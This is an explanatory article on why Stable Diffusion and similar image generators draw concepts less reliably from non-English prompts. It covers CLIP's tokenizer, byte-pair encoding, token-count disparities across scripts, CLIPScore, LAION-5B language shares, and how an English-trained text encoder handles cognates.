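# Why image generators draw fewer concepts correctly from non-English prompts

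## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what concept coverage means

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion is a family of such models that anyone can download, first released in 2022. Its early versions process prompts with one of the two neural networks in CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and intended for English. People also write prompts in other languages, and the pictures they get often show the wrong thing.

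Stable Diffusion 2 draws dogs when asked in English for a photograph of a dog, but the same request in Hebrew produces outdoor scenery that looks vaguely Israeli. The Hebrew words for "airplane" and "face" produce similar scenery. Saxon and Wang (2023) found this while testing nine models in seven languages for *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, had the same problem with Hebrew. DALL-E Mega, an open model trained on English, consistently drew people for the Japanese word for "dog" and green landscapes for the Japanese word for "airplane".

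Each of these models produced a finished picture of something else, with no error message, because of how the system processes the prompt.

### From text to image

The tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are numbered pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Text in non-Latin scripts tends to break into many more tokens than English does. The text encoder, a neural network, then turns the tokens into vectors (lists of numbers). In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, the encoder always outputs 77 vectors: one for a start marker, one for each token of the prompt, one for an end marker, and padding to fill the remaining places. The rest of the system works only with these vectors.

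*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design that Stable Diffusion follows. The system generates a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a separate network, the decoder, expands it into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a latent of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, which is 48 times fewer numbers than the pixels require. To make a picture, the system starts with a latent filled with random numbers, or noise. A denoising network estimates which part of the latent is noise, the system removes some of that noise, and the process repeats, usually for a few dozen steps.

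The denoising network learns this from captioned pictures. During training the developers take the latent of a real image, add a known amount of noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t$, and have the network predict that noise from the noisy latent, the step number $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$. The training adjusts the network to make the squared error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y))\big\|^2$$

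A caption that mentions a dog helps the network predict the image under the noise, so the network gradually learns to associate certain text vectors with certain shapes. It can only learn these associations for the kinds of text vector that appear in training.

Text and image meet in a mechanism called cross-attention. Every position in the latent produces a query vector $Q$, and every text vector produces a key $K$ and a value $V$. The network compares queries with keys and mixes the values accordingly:

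$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. If a position in the latent puts 70 percent of its weight on the vector for "dog", most of the text information that reaches it comes from "dog". *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) lists cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion at four resolutions, from 64 by 64 positions down to 8 by 8, so the prompt affects both the broad layout and finer detail. Plotting the weights as a map shows where in the picture a word takes effect, as *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) does for "bear" and "bird" in Google's Imagen model.

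The vectors for individual words may matter less than such maps suggest. Ding, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, set the attention weights of all the word tokens in Stable Diffusion to zero, keeping only the start and end markers, and image quality did not suffer. The end marker comes after all the words, and its vector sums up the whole prompt. This makes poor encoding of a prompt more damaging, because the image depends heavily on that one vector.

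No step in this sequence checks whether the encoder captured the prompt's meaning. Even if the encoder's vector corresponds to no particular object, cross-attention uses it, and the denoising steps still turn the noise into a plausible picture.

### CLIP, cosine similarity and CLIPScore

CLIP consists of a text encoder and an image encoder, each of which reduces its input to one vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web, so that a caption and its own image would end up with similar vectors. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

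$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but the table uses invented vectors with three entries each and a length of 5.

| Caption | Photo of a dog (3, 4, 0) | Photo of an airplane (0, 4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog" in English (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| "an airplane" in English (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 | 0.96 |
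| "a dog" in Hebrew (3, 0, 4) | 0.36 | 0.48 |

For the dog photo and the English dog caption, the sum is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24. Dividing this by 5×5 gives 0.96.

This kind of training is called contrastive because the model must match each image to its own caption rather than to the other captions in the same batch. Suppose the batch holds only the two English pairs. The training multiplies the cosines by a scaling factor, say 10, and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. The probability of matching the dog photo to the dog caption is then $e^{9.6}/(e^{9.6}+e^{4.8})$, or about 99 percent, so the training has little to correct. If the two cosines had been equal, the probability would have been 50 percent, and the training would have pulled the right pair together and pushed the wrong pair apart.

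The Hebrew row shows what can happen when a language is rare in the training data. If there are hardly any Hebrew captions, training does little to move the Hebrew word's vector towards those of dog pictures. The encoder still returns a vector for the word, and in the invented example that vector is slightly closer to the airplane.

The same cosine can grade a finished picture. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed it as a way of judging captions without human reference texts, and researchers have since used it widely for image generators. For a caption vector $c$ and an image vector $v$ their definition is

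$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 because real cosines between captions and images are much lower than those in the table. Hessel and colleagues generally saw values from about 0 to 0.4 and never a negative one, so the multiplication spreads the scores over roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 becomes a CLIPScore of 0.75. Other papers multiply the cosine by 100 and also call the result CLIPScore, which gives the same picture a score of 30. Scores from different papers can be compared only if one knows which multiplier each paper uses.

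CLIPScore can also be misleading across languages. The standard version encodes the caption with CLIP's own text encoder, which is the component suspected of handling non-English text poorly. A correct picture of a dog could get a low score because the caption was in Hebrew. Saxon and Wang avoid this by comparing every picture with the English word, whatever the language of the prompt.

### The language of the training data

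Nobody outside OpenAI can count how much of CLIP's training text was in English, because the company never released the 400 million image and caption pairs. Hessel and colleagues report that OpenAI collected them using half a million search queries, made up of common words, word pairs and names, and kept up to 20,000 image and caption pairs for each query. In its *Model Card* for the version of CLIP that Stable Diffusion 1 uses, OpenAI wrote that the model had not been "purposefully trained in or evaluated on any languages other than English", and that people should use it only in English. A web collection of this size must still include some captions in other languages, but the card doesn't give a percentage.

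The data behind Stable Diffusion's denoising network are much better known. They come from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image and caption pairs that the non-profit group LAION extracted from a web archive. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, took the short descriptions that websites attach to images and ran a language detector over them. They kept a pair only if the cosine between its image and its text reached 0.28 for English or 0.26 for anything else, with a multilingual version of CLIP doing the scoring outside English. About 90 percent of some 50 billion candidates failed. The rest fell into three parts:

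- 2.32 billion pairs with English text;
- 2.26 billion pairs in more than 100 other languages, with Russian (10.6 percent of this part), French (7.4), German (6.6), Spanish (6.6) and Chinese (6.3) at the top;
- 1.27 billion pairs with no clearly detectable language, often names of products or places.

English therefore makes up about 40 percent of LAION-5B. Russian, the second most common language, has about 240 million pairs, a tenth of the English total. The collection is still far from English-only, and a developer who wanted to build a multilingual image generator could have started from it.

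CompVis, the Munich research group behind Stable Diffusion 1, trained it mostly on the English part of LAION-5B. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the first version trained for 237,000 steps on the English subset and then for 194,000 steps on 170 million high-resolution images from LAION-5B. The card mentions no language filter for the second set, which may be why CompVis describes the captions as "mainly" English. CompVis also reports that results with non-English prompts are "significantly worse than with English-language prompts".

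OpenAI trained Stable Diffusion 1's text encoder for English. CompVis left that encoder unchanged and trained the denoising network on mostly English captions. Better text vectors for Hebrew would therefore help only if they resembled the English vectors that the denoising network was trained on.

### Which model uses which text encoder

Later versions of Stable Diffusion changed the encoder, and test results for "Stable Diffusion" mean little without the version number.

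| Version | Year | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 2022 | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 2022 | OpenCLIP ViT-H |
| SDXL | 2023 | two text encoders |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | 2024 | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenCLIP bigG and Google's T5-XXL |

OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* says LAION developed the new encoder and attributes much of the gain in image quality to it. The model card for version 2.1, also from Stability AI, still warns that the model "will not work as well in other languages". In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) added a second text encoder and tripled the size of the denoising network.

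The bigger change came with version 3 in 2024. Version 3.5, released later that year, kept the same encoders. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5* (2024), the reference code for both versions, lists two CLIP-type encoders and T5-XXL, a large language model from Google trained only on text. Both versions also use a new denoising network, built as a transformer. The prompt still reaches that network only as vectors from the text encoders.

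Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses three text encoders but still does worse with non-English prompts. *PaMuk-Bench* (Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues, November 2026) tested the medium-sized version on 10,200 English prompts and their translations into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian. Its CLIPScore was 27.06 in English and averaged 16.83 across the other six languages. These scores look like cosines of about 0.27 and 0.17 multiplied by 100, because under the original CLIPScore formula the English score would mean a cosine of only 0.11, far too low for pictures that match their captions. Three other automatic measures of image quality and fit to the prompt also fell.

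### Concept possession and concept coverage

An average score over long captions doesn't show which words failed, so Saxon and Wang look at individual concepts. They define a concept as a set of words, one per language, that share a meaning and an everyday use, such as "dog", "perro" and "Hund". A model possesses a concept in a given language if it reliably draws the thing when a very plain prompt names it, such as "a photograph of a dog". One correct picture out of ten would not be enough. Possession is specific to a model, a concept and a language. For example, Stable Diffusion 2 possesses "rabbit" in Spanish and "snow" in Japanese, but not "dog" in Hebrew.

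Concept coverage is how much of a fixed list of concepts a model can draw correctly from prompts in a given language. Saxon and Wang's test, CoCo-CroLa, lists 193 concepts, all tangible nouns for objects, animals, people and natural phenomena. They score each concept on a sliding scale of image similarity, so a concept can be partly covered.

Tests of concept coverage use bare nouns, even though people write more complex prompts, because a model that cannot draw a horse from the Hebrew word is unlikely to draw an astronaut riding one from a Hebrew prompt. In a small pilot study by Saxon and Wang, models tended to succeed on complex prompts in a language when they possessed the concepts in those prompts. Bare nouns also help separate language problems from other problems. CompVis lists "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" among the prompts that Stable Diffusion 1 draws badly, even in English.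 If the Hebrew version also failed, the cause could be the language or the model's general difficulty with such prompts.

Coverage does not measure another well-known problem with image generators, that they make the world look Western. The two problems are easy to confuse because both have to do with whose captions and pictures went into the training data. CompVis reports both in the same paragraph of its model card, where it states that white and Western cultures are often the default in the model's output and that non-English prompts work worse. If a Hindi prompt for a bride produces a woman in a white church gown, the model has still drawn a bride, and the objection is to what kind. A hillside in response to the same prompt would be a failure of concept possession. The Israeli-looking scenery for "face" is also a failure, however well the landscape suits the language, because the prompt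 asked for a face.

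## How CLIP's tokenizer splits text in other languages

The tokenizer is the first place where a Hebrew or Hindi prompt could go wrong. OpenAI published the tokenizer's code with CLIP, and other projects have copied it. The steps below follow the copy in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer*. Roboflow's *Tokenizer*, the version for a later image and text model called Perception Encoder, uses the same splitting rule.

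### Cleaning and the first split

CLIP's tokenizer first repairs damaged characters, converts web codes such as "&amp;amp;" back into ordinary symbols and reduces repeated spaces to one. It then lowercases the text, which changes nothing in Hebrew, Chinese or Hindi because their scripts have no capitals. Hugging Face (2021) released a version that uses a different cleaning program on computers without the repair library, so the same prompt may produce different tokens on two machines.

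Next the program cuts the text into pieces. Each piece is one of the following:

- an English contraction ending, such as 's, 're or 'll;
- an unbroken run of letters;
- a single digit;
- an unbroken run of anything else except spaces.

CLIP's tokenizer first splits "It's a dog's life, 2024!" into twelve pieces: it, 's, a, dog, 's, life, the comma, 2, 0, 2, 4 and the exclamation mark. It can then divide a piece further, but it can't join two of them.

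CLIP's splitting rule breaks up Hindi words. It accepts as letters only the characters that Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, puts in the category "letter" (written `\p{L}` in the code). Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, writes most vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classes those signs as marks. The rule therefore puts them in its last group, together with punctuation. It cuts the Hindi word for "dog", कुत्ता, into six pieces of one character each: the letter k, a sign for u, the letter t, a sign that joins it to the next consonant, another t and a sign for long a.

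Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, studied this fault in language models that took over the same letter class from GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019. They state the consequence as an inequality. If $P(s)$ is the list of pieces that the first split makes from a text $s$, and $T(s)$ is the final list of tokens, then

$$|T(s)| \ge |P(s)|$$

because each piece yields at least one token. For Hindi the letters-only rule sets a minimum of 3.30 tokens per word. A rule that also accepts marks would lower the minimum to 1.12. Thai, Tamil, Bengali and all the other scripts of this type that they examined have the same problem, while Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese text has no such penalty. Hebrew and Arabic mostly escape it because everyday writing omits their vowel marks, but a Hebrew text with the marks restored breaks into about six times as many pieces.

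More training text cannot lower the minimum. Regmi and colleagues first assumed their tokenizer did badly on Nepali because it was trained on too little Nepali. They raised the Nepali share of its training text from 5 to 95 percent, but the number of tokens per word changed by only 1.7 percent. With the corrected rule, the same increase changed it by 33.9 percent.

### Bytes and merges

The tokenizer then converts each piece into bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. The usual encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for each unaccented Latin letter, two for each accented Latin, Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew or Arabic letter, and three for each Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Devanagari character. CLIP's tokenizer also attaches an end-of-word mark to the last byte of every piece. Since कुत्ता is already in six pieces, it gets six marks, as if it were six words.

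Byte-pair encoding joins the bytes into longer tokens. Developers first take a large sample of text and find the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often. They record that pair as the first merge, join it wherever it occurs and count again, until they have as many merges as they want. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the same order. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two merges, b+a and then ba+b. The string "babab" first becomes ba, ba, b and then ba, bab. Because developers choose merges by frequency, the languages with the most text in the sample get most of the merges.

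CLIP's vocabulary consists of:

| Part of the vocabulary | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Single bytes | 256 |
| Single bytes with an end-of-word mark | 256 |
| Results of merges | 48,894 |
| Start marker and end marker | 2 |
| Total | 49,408 |

The program numbers the merged tokens in the order of the merges, starting at 512, so a lower number means an earlier merge. *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port* gives "Hello" as token 3306, which makes it the 2,795th merge, and "magnificent" as token 10724, which makes it the 10,213th. "Magnificently" takes two tokens, and neither is the one for "magnificent", because that token includes the end-of-word mark and can only be used at the end of a word.

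CLIP's tokenizer can encode any text because its vocabulary contains every possible byte. Older language models worked with whole words and replaced rare or new ones with a single "unknown" token (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, *Between words and characters*, 2021), which CLIP never has to do. According to a comment in its code, CLIP uses bytes rather than characters because covering a dataset of 10 billion tokens would take about 5,000 vocabulary entries with characters, but only 256 with bytes.

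CLIP's tokenizer doesn't flag text in languages that the model can't handle. In *Urgent! Weird behavior of CLIPTokenizer when encoding out of vocabulary /non-English text*, a Hugging Face forum user describes trying to find the non-English sentences in a dataset by counting unknown tokens. The method failed because the tokenizer returned ordinary tokens for every language. Converting those tokens back into text also left stray spaces inside non-English words. The splitting rule would cause this in scripts with vowel signs, since the conversion turns every end-of-word mark into a space.

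Finally, the tokenizer adds start and end markers and fits the result into 77 token positions, which leaves 75 for the prompt. If the prompt is longer, OpenMMLab's copy of the tokenizer drops the excess and puts the end marker in the last position.

### "Dog" in five languages

A word takes at most one token per byte and at least one token for each piece the first split produces.

| Language | Word | Pieces | Bytes | Possible number of tokens |
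|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | dog | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Spanish | perro | 1 | 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Hebrew | כלב | 1 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Chinese | 狗 | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Hindi | कुत्ता | 6 | 18 | 6 to 18 |

The exact number of tokens within each range depends on which merges are in the list. "Dog" almost certainly has its own token, since "magnificent" does. The Hebrew word would be a single token only if the list contained merges that build up all six of its bytes, which is unlikely unless OpenAI learned the merges from a good deal of Hebrew.

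Chinese has the same range of token counts as English, so a Chinese prompt for a dog can be short. But Chinese has no spaces between words, so the first split treats a whole phrase as one piece, and only the last character of the phrase gets the end-of-word mark. The character for "dog", 狗, has no mark in the middle of 一张狗的照片 ("a photo of a dog"), but has one when it is the whole prompt. The model therefore receives different tokens for the same word depending on what follows it, which spaces prevent in English.

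### Token counts across languages

GPT-2's tokenizer is a useful guide to how CLIP's tokenizer treats whole sentences. Both build tokens from bytes and use the same letters-only rule, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is about the same size as CLIP's. GPT-2's merges come from different text, so its figures are only approximate for CLIP.

In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) compared token counts for 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. Counts for the same text differed by up to 15 times between languages, even with the tokenizer that ChatGPT and GPT-4 then used. The table shows their GPT-2 token counts and the byte counts for the same sentences, both relative to English.

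| Language | Bytes | GPT-2 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Italian | 1.19 | 2.01 |
| Japanese | 1.27 | 3.00 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 0.93 | 3.21 |
| Arabic | 1.60 | 4.40 |
| Bulgarian | 1.89 | 5.51 |
| Burmese | 3.51 | 16.89 |

A Chinese sentence takes up slightly fewer bytes than its English translation but more than three times as many tokens. The difference comes from the merge list, not UTF-8. The list joins most English bytes into long tokens but leaves most Chinese bytes separate. According to Petrov and colleagues, GPT-2 splits more than half of all Japanese kanji into three tokens each, one per byte. Burmese takes many tokens both because its text is long in bytes and because the tokenizer rarely joins them.

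Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also need many tokens. Vietnamese, which adds many accents to the alphabet, takes 4.54 times as many GPT-2 tokens as English, and more than Arabic.

Some published figures exaggerate the disparity between languages, and others hide it. Chiu (2026), in *TokLens*, reports that GPT-2 uses 56 times more tokens per word in Japanese than in English, but Japanese has no spaces, so a "word" in such a count can be a whole phrase. A figure for T5, one of the text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3, seems to hide the disparity. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes T5's tokenizer as five times more efficient for Chinese than for English and presumes that its vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. More likely, the tokenizer produces so few tokens because it replaces whole runs of Chinese characters with single "unknown"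 tokens. Petrov and colleagues give no figure for Chinese in their tests of Flan-T5, which has the same vocabulary, because they leave out any language in which more than a tenth of the characters come out as unknown.

Newer tokenizers have considerably reduced the gap between English and other languages. Regmi and colleagues measured 10.97 tokens per Nepali word for GPT-2 and 2.32 for GPT-4o, whose splitting rule accepts combining marks. In *Tokka-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss uses 1.3 tokens per word for English, 1.5 for French and 1.7 for German. Image generators that use CLIP don't benefit from these improvements, because CLIP's text encoder has learned one vector for each of the old tokenizer's 49,408 tokens and would have to be retrained to use a new one.

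### Lost length

CLIP has room for only 75 tokens of a prompt, so a long Hindi prompt loses its ending. *Tokka-Bench* finds that GPT-2 uses an average of 7.5 tokens per Hindi word, and *BHARATI* (2026) reports a similar figure, 7.59, for words that average 12.57 bytes. If CLIP's tokenizer does about as well, 75 tokens hold ten Hindi words, compared with 58 English words at GPT-2's rate of 1.28 tokens per word. Even with a perfect list of merges, no more than about 22 Hindi words would fit, because the splitting rule imposes a minimum number of tokens per word.

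Someone who describes a scene in 20 Hindi words may therefore get a picture based on only the first half. The shortened sequence still has an end marker, as a complete prompt would, so nothing in the picture shows that half the description is missing.

### Rarely trained tokens

A model learns a vector for each token from the texts in which that token occurs. If a tokenizer splits Hebrew into single bytes and those bytes rarely appear in training, their vectors will stay close to their random starting values. Recent measurements on language models suggest that this explanation, though plausible, is too simple for CLIP.

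Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, ran 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages through the tokenizers of three language models. They counted the byte tokens that appear only when a tokenizer breaks up a character outside basic Latin. With the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a Chinese model, these tokens made up 0.003 percent of all tokens in Russian, 0.44 percent in Chinese web text and 45 percent in Amharic. In a typical mixture of training text, they made up 0.15 to 0.27 percent.

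The share depends mainly on how well the vocabulary covers a script. On the same Hebrew sample, it was 0.2 percent for Qwen3.8 (vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens), 12 percent for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash (about 200,000) and 44 percent for MiniCPM5-2B (about 131,000). CLIP's vocabulary is much smaller than these, so its tokenizer probably splits much Hebrew text into bytes or very short fragments.

Even a byte that makes up a small share of a very large training set occurs many times. The earlier model Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the median byte of this kind would occur about 700 million times at that scale. They also examined the learned vectors of four models and found that only those for the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8 were still in their initial state.

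CLIP trained on far less text than Qwen3.8. If its 400 million captions average 15 tokens, they contain 6 billion tokens, and at the rate Zhang and colleagues found for Qwen3.8, the median byte would occur roughly 110,000 times in one pass. The true rate for CLIP is unknown, but 110,000 occurrences should be enough to move a byte's vector well away from its starting point. The model has more likely seen the individual bytes of כלב many times but very rarely all six in that order next to a picture of a dog.

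### Fragments shared by unrelated words

The bytes of a Hebrew word are poor clues to its meaning because many other words contain them. In UTF-8, כלב ("dog") is D7 9B D7 9C D7 91. Every Hebrew letter begins with D7, so half the bytes in any Hebrew word are D7. The last four bytes of כלב also spell לב, which means "heart". English words overlap too ("bear" contains "ear"), but a common English word has its own token and vector, so the overlap does no harm.

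Characters from different scripts can also share tokens. The last byte of 狗, the Chinese word for "dog", is 97, which is also the last byte of ירח, the Hebrew word for "moon". If no merge covers either byte, prompts that end in these words end with the same token. Zhang and colleagues found that 88 percent of the non-Latin byte tokens in their estimate are the second or later bytes of a character, which UTF-8 reuses across scripts. Most of what a model learns about such a token may come from accented letters, emoji and languages other than the one in the prompt.

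In Chinese, the overlap in bytes is sometimes helpful. Unicode orders Chinese characters by their graphic components, so the characters for "fox" (狐) and "wolf" (狼) begin with the same two bytes as the one for "dog" (狗). But the characters for "mad" (狂) and "narrow" (狭), which don't name animals, also begin with those bytes.

To tell apart words that share fragments, the text encoder has to combine several tokens into one meaning. It also does this for rare English words, and with enough examples it can learn to do it for Hebrew. It is hard to know how much the shared fragments hurt CLIP in practice, because the argument is based on how the tokenizer works, not on a measured drop in image quality.

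### How much of the failure the tokenizer explains

Truncation cannot explain why models fail on the simplest prompts. Without spaces, "a picture of a dog" is 20 bytes in Hebrew (תמונה של כלב), 18 in Chinese (一张狗的照片) and 48 in Hindi (एक कुत्ते की तस्वीर). Even if the tokenizer merged no bytes, each prompt would fit within CLIP's limit of 75 text tokens. Yet Stable Diffusion 2 draws scenery when asked in Hebrew for a photograph of a dog.

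A prompt in a non-Latin script can also work. Stable Diffusion 2 can draw snow from a Japanese prompt, and the usual Japanese word for snow, 雪, is a single character of three bytes.

Prompts in languages written in Latin letters also produce worse images, although the tokenizer splits them into pieces that are common in English text. Gheorghe and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 in six non-English languages, four of which (Danish, French, Italian and Romanian) use the Latin alphabet. If those four had all matched the English CLIPScore of 27.06, the average for the six would have been at least 18.04, even if Arabic and Hindi had scored zero. The average was 16.83, so at least one of the four must have scored below English. The test doesn't isolate the effect of CLIP's tokenizer, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 also uses T5, and CLIPScore has its own weaknesses outside English. But T5's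 training text included French and Romanian, which should have made those two languages easier.

CLIP may not recognise a word even when its tokenizer splits the word into common tokens. A Japanese CLIP user, nishio, ran the name "bozuman" through the tokenizer and got three tokens, numbers 647, 4091 and 786. All three come from early merges, so the model has probably seen each of them very often, but they don't indicate who or what Bozuman is. The same would apply to a Hebrew word spelled in Latin letters. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums* reports that Tamasheq, a Berber language, needs far fewer tokens in Latin letters than in its own Tifinagh script. However, a model that has never learned the Tamasheq word for "dog" won't recognise it in either script.

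Experiments that change the tokenizer and retrain the model give the most direct evidence, and most of them concern language models. Regmi and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in whether the splitting rule accepted vowel signs. Accepting them cut the number of tokens per Nepali word from 4.78 to 1.58 and, with the same amount of computation, improved the model's predictions of Nepali text by 4.43 percent. That gain is modest for such a large change in the tokens, and it rests on a single training run per model. Foroutan and colleagues altered byte-pair encoding so that each new merge goes to whichever language has the longest encoding at that point. This removed up to 89 percent of the inequality in token counts, but models trained with the new tokenizer performed about as well on 12 multilingual tests as models trained with the ordinary one.

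*CLIPPO* (2022) compares a model that has no tokenizer, and processes text as an image of the written words, with CLIP-style models that use different tokenizers. The tokenizers, including one made for English and some made for many languages, each have 32,000 tokens. All the models were trained on web images with captions in many languages, then tested on matching images with captions. On average, the model without a tokenizer did about as well as the others, though the tokenizer from mT5, a multilingual version of T5, could give better results. The average may hide large losses in particular scripts, but the comparison suggests that an image and text model can learn a language that its tokenizer splits awkwardly if the training data contain enough captions in that language.

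## How an English-trained text encoder reads other languages

After the tokenizer splits a prompt, CLIP's text encoder builds a meaning from the tokens. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, it does this in 24 layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The encoder learned to combine tokens by training on captions that were mostly in English.

An English-trained text encoder can still extract some information from a Spanish or Hebrew prompt. Some words in other languages look like English ones, and some non-English captions ended up in the training data. Even when the encoder doesn't recognize a word, the word's script may have appeared in training next to a certain kind of picture.

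### Words that look like English

"Hotel" and "piano" are spelled the same in English and Spanish, so they produce the same tokens and the encoder starts from the same vectors. Spanish "elefante" shares some letters with "elephant", but "perro" does not resemble "dog". The accents in French "éléphant" prevent it from using the token for the English word, because é has different bytes from e. Similar spelling can also be misleading, since the German word "Gift" means poison.

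*Utilizing Language-Image Pretraining for Efficient and Robust Bilingual Word Alignment* (2022) tested how well an English-trained CLIP handles other languages. Its method, WALIP, builds a bilingual dictionary in two steps. It first uses CLIP to score each word's similarity to 3,000 photographs, and pairs words across the two languages when their scores are similar. "Dog" and "perro", for example, should both score high on photographs of dogs. It then uses these pairs to align two sets of word vectors, each learned from Wikipedia text in one language, and finds translations for the remaining words.

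WALIP normally uses a separate CLIP model for each language. When it used the English model for every language, its first step became less accurate for all language pairs. The finished dictionaries for Italian, French, Spanish and German were nearly as good as before, but the Russian one had almost no correct translations.

This could suggest that CLIP reads the four languages in Latin letters fairly well. However, the same paper reports a test in which a simple rule replaced CLIP in the first step. The rule pairs the words that share the longest string of letters. The table shows the percentage of words each version translated correctly.

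| From English to | WALIP with a CLIP model for each language | Pairing by shared letters |
|---|---|---|
| French | 92.6 | 92.0 |
| Spanish | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| German | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Italian | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| Russian | 82.7 | 0.0 |
| Korean | 62.3 | 0.2 |

Shared letters alone are enough to build the dictionary for the first four languages, because the Wikipedia vectors can fill in the rest from a limited number of correct word pairs. The English CLIP model therefore probably recognised a fair number of cognates (related words with similar spelling), but the experiment provides little evidence about whether it recognises words unlike their English equivalents, such as "perro" (Spanish for "dog").

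*Globetrotter* (2020) tests this more directly by having CLIP match pictures with text. In languages other than English, CLIP did about ten times worse than a model built for many languages, though better than the 1 percent expected from guessing.

### How much a small change in spelling matters

A cognate is in effect a misspelt English word, so CLIP's response to typing errors gives some idea of how well it can use cognates. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, had seven CLIP-type models rank about a million video frames by how well they matched each of 190 English search queries. They then altered the queries and compared the new rankings with the old ones.

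Typing errors and changes in punctuation or capitals left the top results fairly similar. Replacing words with synonyms or rephrasing the query changed them much more, even though the meaning stayed the same. Small edits still had more effect than they should. For example, adding a full stop to the end of a query changed some of the results.

Tran and Rossetto call a change in the ranking "instability", and they measure "brittleness" by comparing it with how far the edit moved the query's vector:

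$$\text{brittleness} = \log\left(\frac{\text{instability} \times \text{average distance between different queries}}{\text{distance between the original and the edited query}}\right)$$

Suppose different queries are 0.5 apart on average. If a full stop moves a query by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2, its brittleness is log(10), or 2.3. A paraphrase that moves the query by 0.15 and causes an instability of 0.6 has a brittleness of only log(2), or 0.7. The full stop changes the results less than the paraphrase does, but more relative to how far it moves the query. The seven models were likewise most brittle to trivial edits. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on misspelt text was among the most stable, so further training can reduce the problem.

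These results suggest that CLIP can often interpret an English sentence with one slightly unfamiliar word. A Spanish prompt is harder because nearly every word differs from the English, including the small ones that connect the nouns. Tran and Rossetto tested only English queries, so their results don't measure how quickly CLIP loses the meaning as more words change.

### Foreign captions in English training data

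CLIP could learn "perro" properly if its training data included enough Spanish captions. Filters for English text let some other languages through. One of the sample captions that Schuhmann and colleagues print from the English part of LAION-5B is for a BMW and contains the German word "Dekor". If 1 percent of the captions in the English part were in other languages, that would be about 23 million captions. Some English captions also end up outside the English part. "Peugeot 308 2013 sedan" is in the multilingual part, and an English headline about the pop group Little Mix is among the captions whose language the detector couldn't determine.

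Such small shares of foreign text can matter in language models. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language detector over six collections of supposedly English text and found between 300,000 and 406 million foreign tokens in each. Some lines paired an English word or sentence with its translation. In the training data of RoBERTa, an English language model, 0.78 percent of the text was foreign, and no single foreign language exceeded 0.15 percent.

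RoBERTa was better at predicting missing words in languages that its training data contained more of, with a correlation of 0.67 to 0.69 across languages. Its performance correlated less strongly with a language's similarity to English, at about 0.33. For BERT, an older model, neither correlation was statistically significant, possibly because its tokenizer replaces many non-Latin words with "unknown" tokens. Blevins and Zettlemoyer didn't retrain any model on purely English text, so they couldn't confirm that the stray non-English text in the training data was the cause.

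*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) suggests that stray text isn't the whole explanation. It checked the training text of Goldfish, a family of language models that each learned a single language. A model trained on 1,000 megabytes had seen at most about 1 megabyte of English, too little to account for the similarities the paper found between models of different languages. Such similarities may not help CLIP much, because two models can organise their words in similar ways without either one encoding which foreign word corresponds to "dog".

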